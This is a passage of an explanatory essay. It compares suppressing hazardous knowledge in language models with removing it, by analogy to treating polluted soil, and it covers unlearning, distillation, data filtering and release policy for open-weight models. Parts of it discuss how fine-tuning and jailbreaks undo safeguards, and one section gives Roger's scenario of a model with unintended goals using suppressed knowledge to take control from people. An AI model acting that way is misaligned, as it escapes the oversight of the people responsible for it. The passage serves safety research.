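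The unlearned model then serves as the teacher. Distillation usually continues until the damaged copy regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills it should keep. Because the copy is trained to match the teacher's outputs, training does not reward it for relearning the suppressed skill.

More damage made the result more durable, but the repair then took more computing. For Korean, the benefit was visible with α at 0.2 and grew roughly in line with the computing used. For arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before the gain was substantial. At the strongest settings, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

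Results on WMDP were less impressive. The researchers applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, with α at 0.25 and no noise. The model relearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance of durability and general ability. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, because they distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the model's original training data, compared with 20% to 35% in the smaller experiments. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a full repair would make unlearning as durable in a model of this size as in the small ones.

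One of the researchers has since argued that unlearning probably can't be durable without a lot of compute. Training finds weights that help with many predictions at once, so what people think of as a single ability depends on structure shared with other abilities. Removing the ability means rebuilding that structure, and the compute needed should rise with the amount that has to change. By this argument, durable removal requires heavy damage to the weights, though such damage doesn't guarantee it.

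This is an inference from the failure of existing methods and from small experiments, not a proven result. REX and CIR are partial counterexamples because some of their effect on finished models lasted, but neither has removed knowledge completely and durably. So far, the evidence fits this argument better than the hope that a method could clean a finished model completely with little compute.

### Costs, and what suits an existing model

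The table compares the routes, using the small experiments for unlearning and distillation and the work of O'Brien and colleagues for filtering.

| Route | Computing | Labels needed | Works on an existing model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning in place | 10 to 500 training steps | Small forget and retain sets | Yes |
| Unlearning, then UNDO at its strongest | 60–80% of retraining | Small forget and retain sets | Yes |
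| Unlearning, then distillation into random weights | About as much as the original training | Small forget and retain sets | Yes |
| Data filtering | A full training run, plus under 1% for the filter | A decision on every document | No |

In the arithmetic experiment, pushing the model towards random guesses took 10 training steps, while the original training and the distillation into random weights took 1,000 steps each.

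Filtering is the better choice for a model that hasn't been trained yet, because the developer has to pay for the training run anyway and the filter adds little to the cost. Retraining a finished model on filtered text means paying for the whole run again. UNDO might save a fifth to two-fifths of that cost, and it doesn't require sorting the entire training collection. It still requires a large amount of suitable text, which few people other than the original developer have.

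Distillation makes most sense for a developer who already planned to do it. Companies often distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Unlearning the large model first adds only a few hundred steps, and the small model may then lack the latent knowledge. If the developer has no such plans, unlearning in place is the only option that takes little compute, and the knowledge will probably stay in the weights. Developers can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so none of these methods can clean those copies.

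## Where does the comparison with soil fail?

Unlike cadmium, hazardous knowledge in a language model can be copied or worked out from other knowledge. People also try to extract it, whereas few try to get cadmium out of treated soil. The knowledge overlaps with useful science, and a developer could in principle destroy it in place. Some of these differences favour removal and others favour suppression.

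### Copies

Each kilogram of cadmium in the harvest is a kilogram removed from the field. Knowledge in a model can't be tracked this way, because two parts of the model can hold the same fact, and finding it in one doesn't show that it has left the other. In REX, putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 restored nearly all its biology score, a result Jin and colleagues call "separation rather than destruction". Yet before the cleanup, the model had also scored well above chance without those experts.

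Copying also limits what any treatment can achieve outside the model. Deleting virology from one model leaves it in the papers the model learned from, in other models and in older copies of the same model. Stabilised soil fails one site at a time, but a person who undoes the suppression in an open-weight model can publish the restored weights for everyone. Someone who teaches a filtered model the missing subject can publish the result too, but the teaching takes much more work than undoing suppression.

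This favours removal, and so does the lack of waste. A harvest contaminated with cadmium must go to a landfill, whereas a developer can erase the removed experts. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a system that uses REX, whose developer instead keeps the experts for later training.

### Knowledge that comes back from outside

A language model can sometimes rebuild missing knowledge from what it still has, whereas clean soil can't make cadmium out of its remaining elements, although dust or irrigation water can pollute it again.

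In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that for this reason even perfect removal can't control what a model does. They divide knowledge into *axioms*, which are given facts, and *theorems*, which follow from them. In their example, the axioms are six animal features: ears, eyes, a tail, large size, stripes and galloping. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A large striped cat is a tiger, and a large striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

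Suppose a developer removes the tiger. The model still needs size and stripes to recognise zebras, so a user can describe a large striped cat, under any name, and the model can reason about tigers again. In symbols,

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X),

where M is the original model, M′ is the model after unlearning and X is a set of questions about the removed material. A better removal method would not help, because the argument already assumes the best possible result, a model that never saw the material. Their more serious example is a model that has never met the word "bomb" but knows chemistry. It might still derive a recipe once a user describes a substance with the right properties.

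Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, make a similar argument about computer security, where a model might rebuild an attack from basic programming concepts. They think unlearning is most promising for private data, where the developer can identify the exact items to delete.

Neither paper tests how often this works, which probably depends on what is missing. A tiger can be defined in one sentence, but many laboratory details are known only from measurement and cannot be deduced from general biology.

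The argument is stronger for more capable models. Better reasoning lets a model derive more from the same axioms, and a search tool lets it fetch the axioms it lacks, so the user no longer has to know what to supply. O'Brien and colleagues put abstracts in the prompts of their filtered models, which then answered questions about those abstracts well. A page found by a search enters the prompt in the same way. Shumailov and colleagues count evidence a model can retrieve as part of its knowledge, and by that definition nobody can remove public information from a model connected to the internet.

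Removal would still matter for information that isn't online. It would also force the model to search for the rest, and a company running the model can monitor those searches. But someone running an open-weight model on their own can attach any search tool without being monitored.

This difference from soil favours suppression, at least for models a company runs itself, because a filter or a refusal can block an answer wherever the information came from. Shumailov and colleagues recommend filters for this reason, but they expect filters to have limits too, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

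### Facts that follow from other facts

A developer could also try to remove the facts from which the hazardous fact can be deduced. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this goal *deep unlearning*. The target fact must not follow from what the model still knows after unlearning. For example, to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, a model must also forget that Arthur is Ron's father or that he is Ginny's.

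Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried this with 100 relations between Harry Potter characters. For each relation, they searched the model for chains of other facts that implied it. They then made the model unlearn the target relations alone, the targets with every supporting fact, or the targets with a *minimum cut*, the smallest set of facts whose removal breaks every chain they found. The table gives the results for gradient ascent on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The chain score runs from 0 to 1. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong, and as partly broken if the model becomes less confident.

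| Facts unlearned | Chains broken | Answers about nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Targets only | 0.55 | 89% | 74% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.69 | 91% | 70% |

Removing every supporting fact destroyed the model's usefulness, and the minimum cut left many chains intact. Results were better on Qwen3.5-27B, where removing all the supporting facts raised the chain score from 0.80 to 0.96 and left 71% of answers about nearby facts unchanged. But the minimum cut became less effective as the list of targets grew. On Qwen3.5-27B, the average chain score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

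These scores measure whether the supporting facts survive, but a model that keeps those facts might still not make the inference. They were also measured right after unlearning with methods that mostly suppress knowledge, so further training might repair the chains. The search can also miss chains. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) cites tests in which models often reached a fact by another route after losing the intermediate steps. For hazardous knowledge, a developer would have to map every combination of harmless facts that leads to a weapon, and that map would itself be dangerous.

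### Shared weights and shared content

Hazardous knowledge lacks the exact definition that a pollutant such as cadmium has. It also overlaps with useful science, both in the facts themselves and in the model weights that store them.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, prove that overlap inside a model sets a limit on clean removal. They studied models that generate images from text. If a model must forget horses, its internal signals for horses occupy a region that partly overlaps with the regions for donkeys and other concepts. Their bound is

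γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L.

Here κ is the share of the horse region that overlaps with other concepts, and ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces a horse. γ limits how far the signals for other concepts move on average, and L describes how strongly the images respond to that movement. With L fixed, doubling the overlap doubles the minimum damage. If κ is above zero, perfect erasure (ε = 0) must cause some damage.

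None of the 13 methods tested combined strong erasure with good preservation of related concepts. STEREO almost eliminated indirect leaks, such as a horse appearing for "a jockey at the racetrack", but preserved only 18% of the model's ability to draw related concepts. SEOT preserved 85% but still drew the target on about a quarter of indirect prompts. STEREO also preserved less when the estimated overlap was higher, with 32% preserved when the target was a castle (overlap 0.27) and 2% when it was a dog (0.89).

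The proof assumes that the images can change only if these signals change, so it doesn't cover a filter that checks finished images. It also concerns image models, but some results from language models look similar. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) used pairs of hazardous and harmless questions from the same field. Its method finds the directions in the model's internal signals that the harmless questions use, then blocks any weight change that acts along them. In the layers it edits, those directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, which seemed to leave plenty of room for other changes.

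In practice, models still lost general knowledge along with hazardous knowledge. Granite-4.2-3B dropped from 38.4% to 28.1% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but also from 52.4% to 32.3% on MMLU. Qwen3.5-4B kept its general ability, and its rate of answering direct harmful requests fell from 17.9% to 1.5%, but its cybersecurity score fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusing and leaves the facts in place.

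However, training can reduce the overlap between subjects in a model's weights. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text and varied the share of training steps that used SGTM from none to all. More SGTM separated biology further from other subjects. They then applied ordinary unlearning to each model, rather than deleting the marked weights, and compared the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the model trained without SGTM. With a third method, the damage was only 1.3 times smaller. SGTM may have changed the models in other ways too, but the training text and unlearning methods were the same for all six.

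Separate training can't help when a fact is both useful and dangerous. Barez and colleagues point out that a model with no detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. Refusal training can in principle take the purpose of a request into account, whereas removal denies the fact to everyone who uses that version of the model. Entanglement therefore favours suppression, more strongly in finished models than in those trained from the start to keep subjects apart.

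### Weather and attackers

Unlike rain on a treated field, an attacker can search for the weakest spot. A site manager can estimate how much acid will fall over the next 20 years and choose a dose of lime to match. Someone attacking a language model can try many methods, keep whichever works and share it with other attackers. If each of 50 independent attacks had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attacks overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the average success rate would still understate the risk.

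Barez and colleagues therefore want tests in which people try to recover the knowledge. They warn that focusing on a few standard measures can leave other failures unnoticed.

This difference favours removal. An attacker can recover suppressed knowledge with a clever prompt or a better learning rate when fine-tuning, but has to supply any knowledge that has been removed. Suppression also fails when no one is attacking the model, as when ordinary fine-tuning undid most of RMU's effect on biology.

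### Destruction in place

Microbes can break down fuel or a pesticide in the soil, leaving nothing to contain or carry away. A model's knowledge is more like these pollutants than like metal, because it depends on how the weights are arranged, and training can rearrange them.

*Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes the clearest case of selective destruction. Its model stores facts from the text it is reading as a sum of vectors, outside the trained weights. Subtracting one fact's vectors lowered recall of that fact to chance without harming recall of the other four facts in the test. This works because the store is a plain sum. Pretraining doesn't produce such a sum, since each update depends on the weights left by earlier updates.

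In trained weights, some methods do more than hide an answer. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how closely facts were connected to others in the model. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, and the correlation between connectedness and recall averaged 0.39 to 0.51. A method that overrides answers with generic ones weakened this correlation. A form of gradient ascent reversed it in all eight combinations of model and subject, so better-connected facts became less likely to survive. Suppressing outputs alone should shrink the correlation towards zero, not reverse it. However, the reversed correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.25), and a fact the model can't recall may still come back with training.

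*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines a model simple enough to measure suppression and removal separately. Training stopped the model from outputting one attribute of its input while it continued to output others. In some cases, a small adjustment made the suppressed output useful again. In others, it did not, and training on the remaining outputs could weaken the model's internal representation of the suppressed attribute. An objective that only targets the output can therefore destroy the underlying information as a side effect.

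The best candidates so far for removing knowledge from language models are limited. Deeb and Roger found little or nothing left of some invented birthdays after unlearning, but the model had only just learned them. Distillation into random weights and the strongest form of UNDO rebuild most or all of the model.

REX may also destroy some knowledge in the experts that remain, although part of the loss may come from turning some of those experts down, which might be reversible. If knowledge can be destroyed, that is a reason to prefer removal, but no method has yet been shown to destroy knowledge of a chosen subject in a large finished model and leave the rest intact.

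### What still holds

The distinction between what is present and what is available still holds despite all these differences. It applies whether or not the pollutant is a metal, and whether or not the change in conditions is natural. Jin and colleagues conclude from it that researchers should compare methods on the model as delivered, after its later training.

For a language model, the relevant conditions also include the tools around it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) treats facts as uncertain and inferable from one another, and proposes testing unlearning with a powerful language model as the adversary. A treated model could pass such a test today and fail it in a year against a better adversary, even with its weights unchanged. The soils Stigliani describes can likewise cross a threshold without any new pollution.

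## When is suppression enough, and when is removal needed?

Suppression can be enough when someone controls the model, watches how people use it and can repair a safeguard that fails. Nobody can do this once the weights are public, so the case for removal is then much stronger. American law on polluted land has drawn a similar distinction since 1986.

### How clean-up law chooses a remedy

Under Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up badly polluted sites, officials should prefer treatment that "permanently and significantly reduces the volume, toxicity or mobility" of a hazardous substance (U.S. Code, *Cleanup standards*). Binding a metal reduces its mobility, so stabilisation can qualify even though all the metal stays in the ground. Permanence is the harder condition to meet, and metallic iron came closer to meeting it at Jiangxi than lime did.

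The least favoured option is to take waste off the site untreated when a practicable treatment exists. Moving polluted soil to a landfill leaves the metal in it no less dangerous. Officials must also weigh the long-term uncertainties of landfill, the costs of maintenance and of a second clean-up if the remedy fails, and the dangers of digging and transport. If they choose a remedy without the preferred kind of treatment, they must publish their reasons.

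Permanence is only one of the federal criteria for choosing a remedy listed in the National Academies' *Remedial Objectives, Remedy Selection, and Site Closure*. Every remedy must protect people and the environment and comply with applicable standards. Officials then weigh permanence and reduced pollutant mobility against practical matters, such as how easy the remedy is to carry out. They can therefore choose a less permanent remedy if it meets both requirements.

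A regulation quoted by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a review at least every five years of sites where hazardous substances remain "above levels that allow for unlimited use and unrestricted exposure". According to EPA's *Superfund five year reviews*, the reviews continue for as long as future uses remain restricted. A stabilised site may therefore need them indefinitely, while they can stop at a site that is clean enough for any use.

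Legal controls on land use often supplement treatment. The State of Oklahoma's *Land use restrictions* gives a deed restriction as an example, and notes that the EPA expects treatment or engineering to deal with the worst waste. In a fact sheet, the EPA advises site managers to combine several controls, because all of them have weaknesses, and to get assurances, in writing if possible, from whoever will monitor and enforce them.

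### Who looks after a model

The same considerations apply to a language model, and the answers depend mostly on who holds the weights.

| | Stabilised site | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The owner, within legal limits | The company | Anyone with a copy |
| Who monitors it? | The EPA or another lead agency | The company | Nobody |
| Can the remedy be repeated? | Yes, with more additives | Yes, with new filters or training | Only in new releases |
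| How long does a failure last? | Until someone finds and treats it | Until the company finds and repairs it | As long as people use the copies |

The last row can matter more than the quality of the safeguard. As a rough guide,

expected harm = chance of failure × harm per month after failure × months until repair.

Suppose a hosted model's safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and the company would need three days, or a tenth of a month, to repair it. A released model's safeguard has only a 5% chance of failing, but people would keep using the model for two years after a failure. If a failure does the same harm per month for either model, the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 months' worth for the hosted model and 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months' worth for the released one. The released model's expected harm is 24 times as great, even though its safeguard is a tenth as likely to fail. These figures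 are invented, but they show why a developer judging a safeguard needs to consider who will repair it.

A licence that forbids harmful uses is the closest thing released weights have to a deed restriction. It is weaker, because a deed restriction stays with the land. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that licence terms often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads the new version. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models.

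### A hosted model with trusted users

A company might run a model on its own servers for the general public and a few hundred vaccine researchers. It would train the model to refuse hazardous requests, filter questions and answers, and relax these limits for the researchers after checking their identities. If someone published a prompt that defeated the refusals, the company could block it, search its records for people who had used it, and close their accounts.

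These safeguards will sometimes fail. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts. On a hosted model, though, each attempt risks discovery. If a monitor had an independent 20% chance of flagging each attempt, the chance of all ten going unnoticed would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An attacker can improve those odds by spreading the attempts over many accounts, but someone who has downloaded the weights can make thousands of attempts in private.

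In language models, suppression works best against harms that come in many small incidents, such as fraudulent emails. Each incident does limited damage, and the company can learn from the early ones and prevent most of the rest. Suppression is less adequate when a single incident could be catastrophic. If one set of answers helped someone start an epidemic, repairing the filter three days later would make little difference.

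Removing the knowledge would protect against that case but also deprive the vaccine researchers of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that unlearning can make a model substantially safer but limits some beneficial uses. The usual answer is access control. With removable modules or experts, the company can reserve the full model for researchers it has vetted.

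The hard part is then vetting users. Roger, who developed the test on held-back facts with Deeb, points out that a company can almost never tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker. It must also consider misuse by its own staff. The company therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as an employer's confirmation and a description of the project. These checks will exclude some honest researchers who have no institution to vouch for them.

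A hosted model's weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could strip out the refusals just as the user of an open-weight model can, and the company could no longer monitor or repair that copy. If the company keeps separate versions, it can protect the full version more strongly and limit it to fewer machines and people.

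### Roger's case for removal

Roger argued in 2024 for removing some information from models even when the developer keeps control of the models, partly to prevent misuse. A new jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) can bring out any knowledge the developer has only suppressed, but not knowledge the developer has removed.

He was also concerned that the model itself might pursue goals its developers did not intend. Refusal offers little protection in that case because it depends on the model's behaviour, and the model could use the suppressed knowledge when it suited those goals. Without the knowledge, the model would be less able to take control from people.

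Roger distinguished between information that a model would find very hard to rediscover and information it could probably work out given enough time. Removing the harder kind helps directly. Removing the easier kind can still help, because current models do much of their long reasoning in writing. Unlike a model that remembered a dangerous fact, one that had to reconstruct it would probably leave traces in its text, where even basic monitoring might catch them.

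This lets monitoring and removal support each other, and it is a better argument for removal in hosted models than the fear of jailbreaks alone. The argument also depends on a removal method that works, and Roger thought that 2024 methods were much closer to refusal training than to true removal. He expected that as models improved, there would be more abilities that nobody could usefully remove, and he did not expect removal to contain a radically superintelligent system. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so they can probably rediscover more than he assumed. His argument now applies best to details that people learned by experiment and a model could not deduce.

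### An open-weight release

A developer who wants to publish the weights of a finished model should assume that someone will remove the refusals, and should test beforehand what the model can do without them. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that versions fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability.

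Suppression is enough if the model would be acceptably safe with the suppression removed. Refusals still help by preventing accidents and discouraging casual misuse. Such a model is like land that is clean enough for "unlimited use". Published weights should meet this standard, because anyone can use them for any purpose from the first day and nobody can restrict them later.

If a model would be too dangerous without its safeguards, more refusal training won't solve the problem. Tse and colleagues observe that one professional team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. The safeguards therefore have to withstand the most capable person who wants to break them, even though most people who download a model lack the skill or motive to remove them.

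The developer then has to remove the knowledge, keep the model hosted or limit who receives the weights. Ordinary unlearning is a poor basis for release, because fine-tuning on harmless text can undo much of it. If the developer can afford another training run, the evidence for filtering the training data is stronger. Cutting experts out of the finished model partly reduces the hazardous knowledge, and the developer would have to repeat the worst-case test to see whether the reduction was enough. That test should include search tools and user-supplied documents, since these can replace some of the lost knowledge.

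Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to find problems. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. The company then widened access and offered the model through its own servers, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging can improve the decision to publish, but publication still can't be reversed. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take down a dangerous model, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has already copied it can share it elsewhere.

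Limiting downloads to approved users has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because one of them may leak the weights. Keeping the model hosted avoids this but gives up the benefits of open weights. Bengio and colleagues mention developers who adapt open-weight models to neglected languages, and users who run them on their own devices to keep private data on site. Removal could serve these people better than withholding the weights. A developer could release a model without the hazardous virology and let virologists apply for hosted access to the full version. Most users of the open model would lose little, though medical and biological users would notice gaps in neighbouring subjects.

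### Official and developer positions in 2026

According to the main expert assessments of 2026, unlearning is not yet dependable on released weights. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had found it difficult to make unlearning resist harmful fine-tuning. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of such fine-tuning. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of leading AI companies. It lists tamper-resistant unlearning as a research priority and describes data filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove.

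Tse and colleagues, whose position Z.AI endorsed in November, conclude more bluntly that unlearning hides hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. They call filtering one of the most durable defences. They see promise in removable modules but note that researchers have demonstrated them only at small scale.

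These assessments are less independent than they look. Stephen Casper worked on the first two and commented on the third, while Brian Tse and Oskar Galeev contributed to both the second and the third. All three also rely on the filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues. Their agreement is still some evidence, especially because Z.AI publishes open weights and has a commercial reason to present safeguards as stronger than they are.

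None of the three treats filtering as sufficient. All favour combining several imperfect safeguards so that if one fails, another may still work, much as the EPA advises for land-use controls. The safeguards have to fail for different reasons. On released weights, a single round of fine-tuning can undo both the refusals and the unlearning, and the user can switch off an external filter. A better second safeguard is one that doesn't depend on the model. The Singapore document recommends screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from making a pathogen regardless of which model they had used or what was left in its weights.

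Tse and colleagues also propose a stricter threshold for open weights. The same measured ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in a model that the developer intends to publish, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them. They sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, even modified versions pose a broadly acceptable risk, and the developer can publish the weights.
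- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

The framework is voluntary and lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Publishing also remains an option in the US, where the government debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

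The closest counterpart to Superfund's five-year review is the advice from Tse and colleagues that developers periodically reconsider their thresholds as capabilities accumulate. A Superfund review can lead officials to treat the same site again, but reconsidering thresholds can only change what a developer releases next.

### What cleaning one model achieves

The value of removing knowledge from one model depends on what else an attacker can use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Even if all closed models had become perfectly safe that day, an attacker could still have downloaded a model roughly as capable as the best closed models were three months earlier.

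Removing hazardous knowledge from only the closed models would therefore keep attackers about three months behind, as long as the gap stayed the same. Removing it from Kimi K3.1 Pro too would push them to the next-best open model, but this would add at most 84 days on Raschka's measure because Ergo would still be available. Removing it from Ergo alone would achieve almost nothing while Kimi still had it. So removal is most useful in the strongest open-weight model, because attackers have no equal substitute.

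This calculation assumes that overall scores track dangerous abilities, which is only roughly true. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a larger gap for cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index. The Singapore document gives gaps of 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

A delay of a few months is more useful against some threats than others. Software companies can use the time to find and repair flaws, and attacks on those flaws then stop working on updated machines. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous doesn't become obsolete in this way, although health authorities could use the time to prepare vaccines and improve screening. Unfortunately, cyberattack skills are especially hard to remove because they overlap so much with ordinary programming.

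Some argue that, because substitutes are available, a developer should consider only *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose. On this view, if a model is no more dangerous than one already in circulation, its developer gains little by removing hazardous knowledge, and its users lose useful knowledge. Tse and colleagues accept a version of this view when they recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier.

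The reasoning is sound for a single release but can mislead over a series. If each of ten successive models gives an attacker 5% more help than the one before, each increase looks small, but the tenth model gives 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times as much help as the model before the first. Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation. A developer can guard against it by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do without any language model.

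Removal would be more valuable if developers cooperated. If the makers of all the leading open-weight models filtered out the same hazardous material, an attacker would have to use a much older model or teach a new one the subject. Casper and colleagues think shared filters for material such as bioweapon protocols are well suited to cooperation, because developers can pass them on easily and gain nothing from training on that material.
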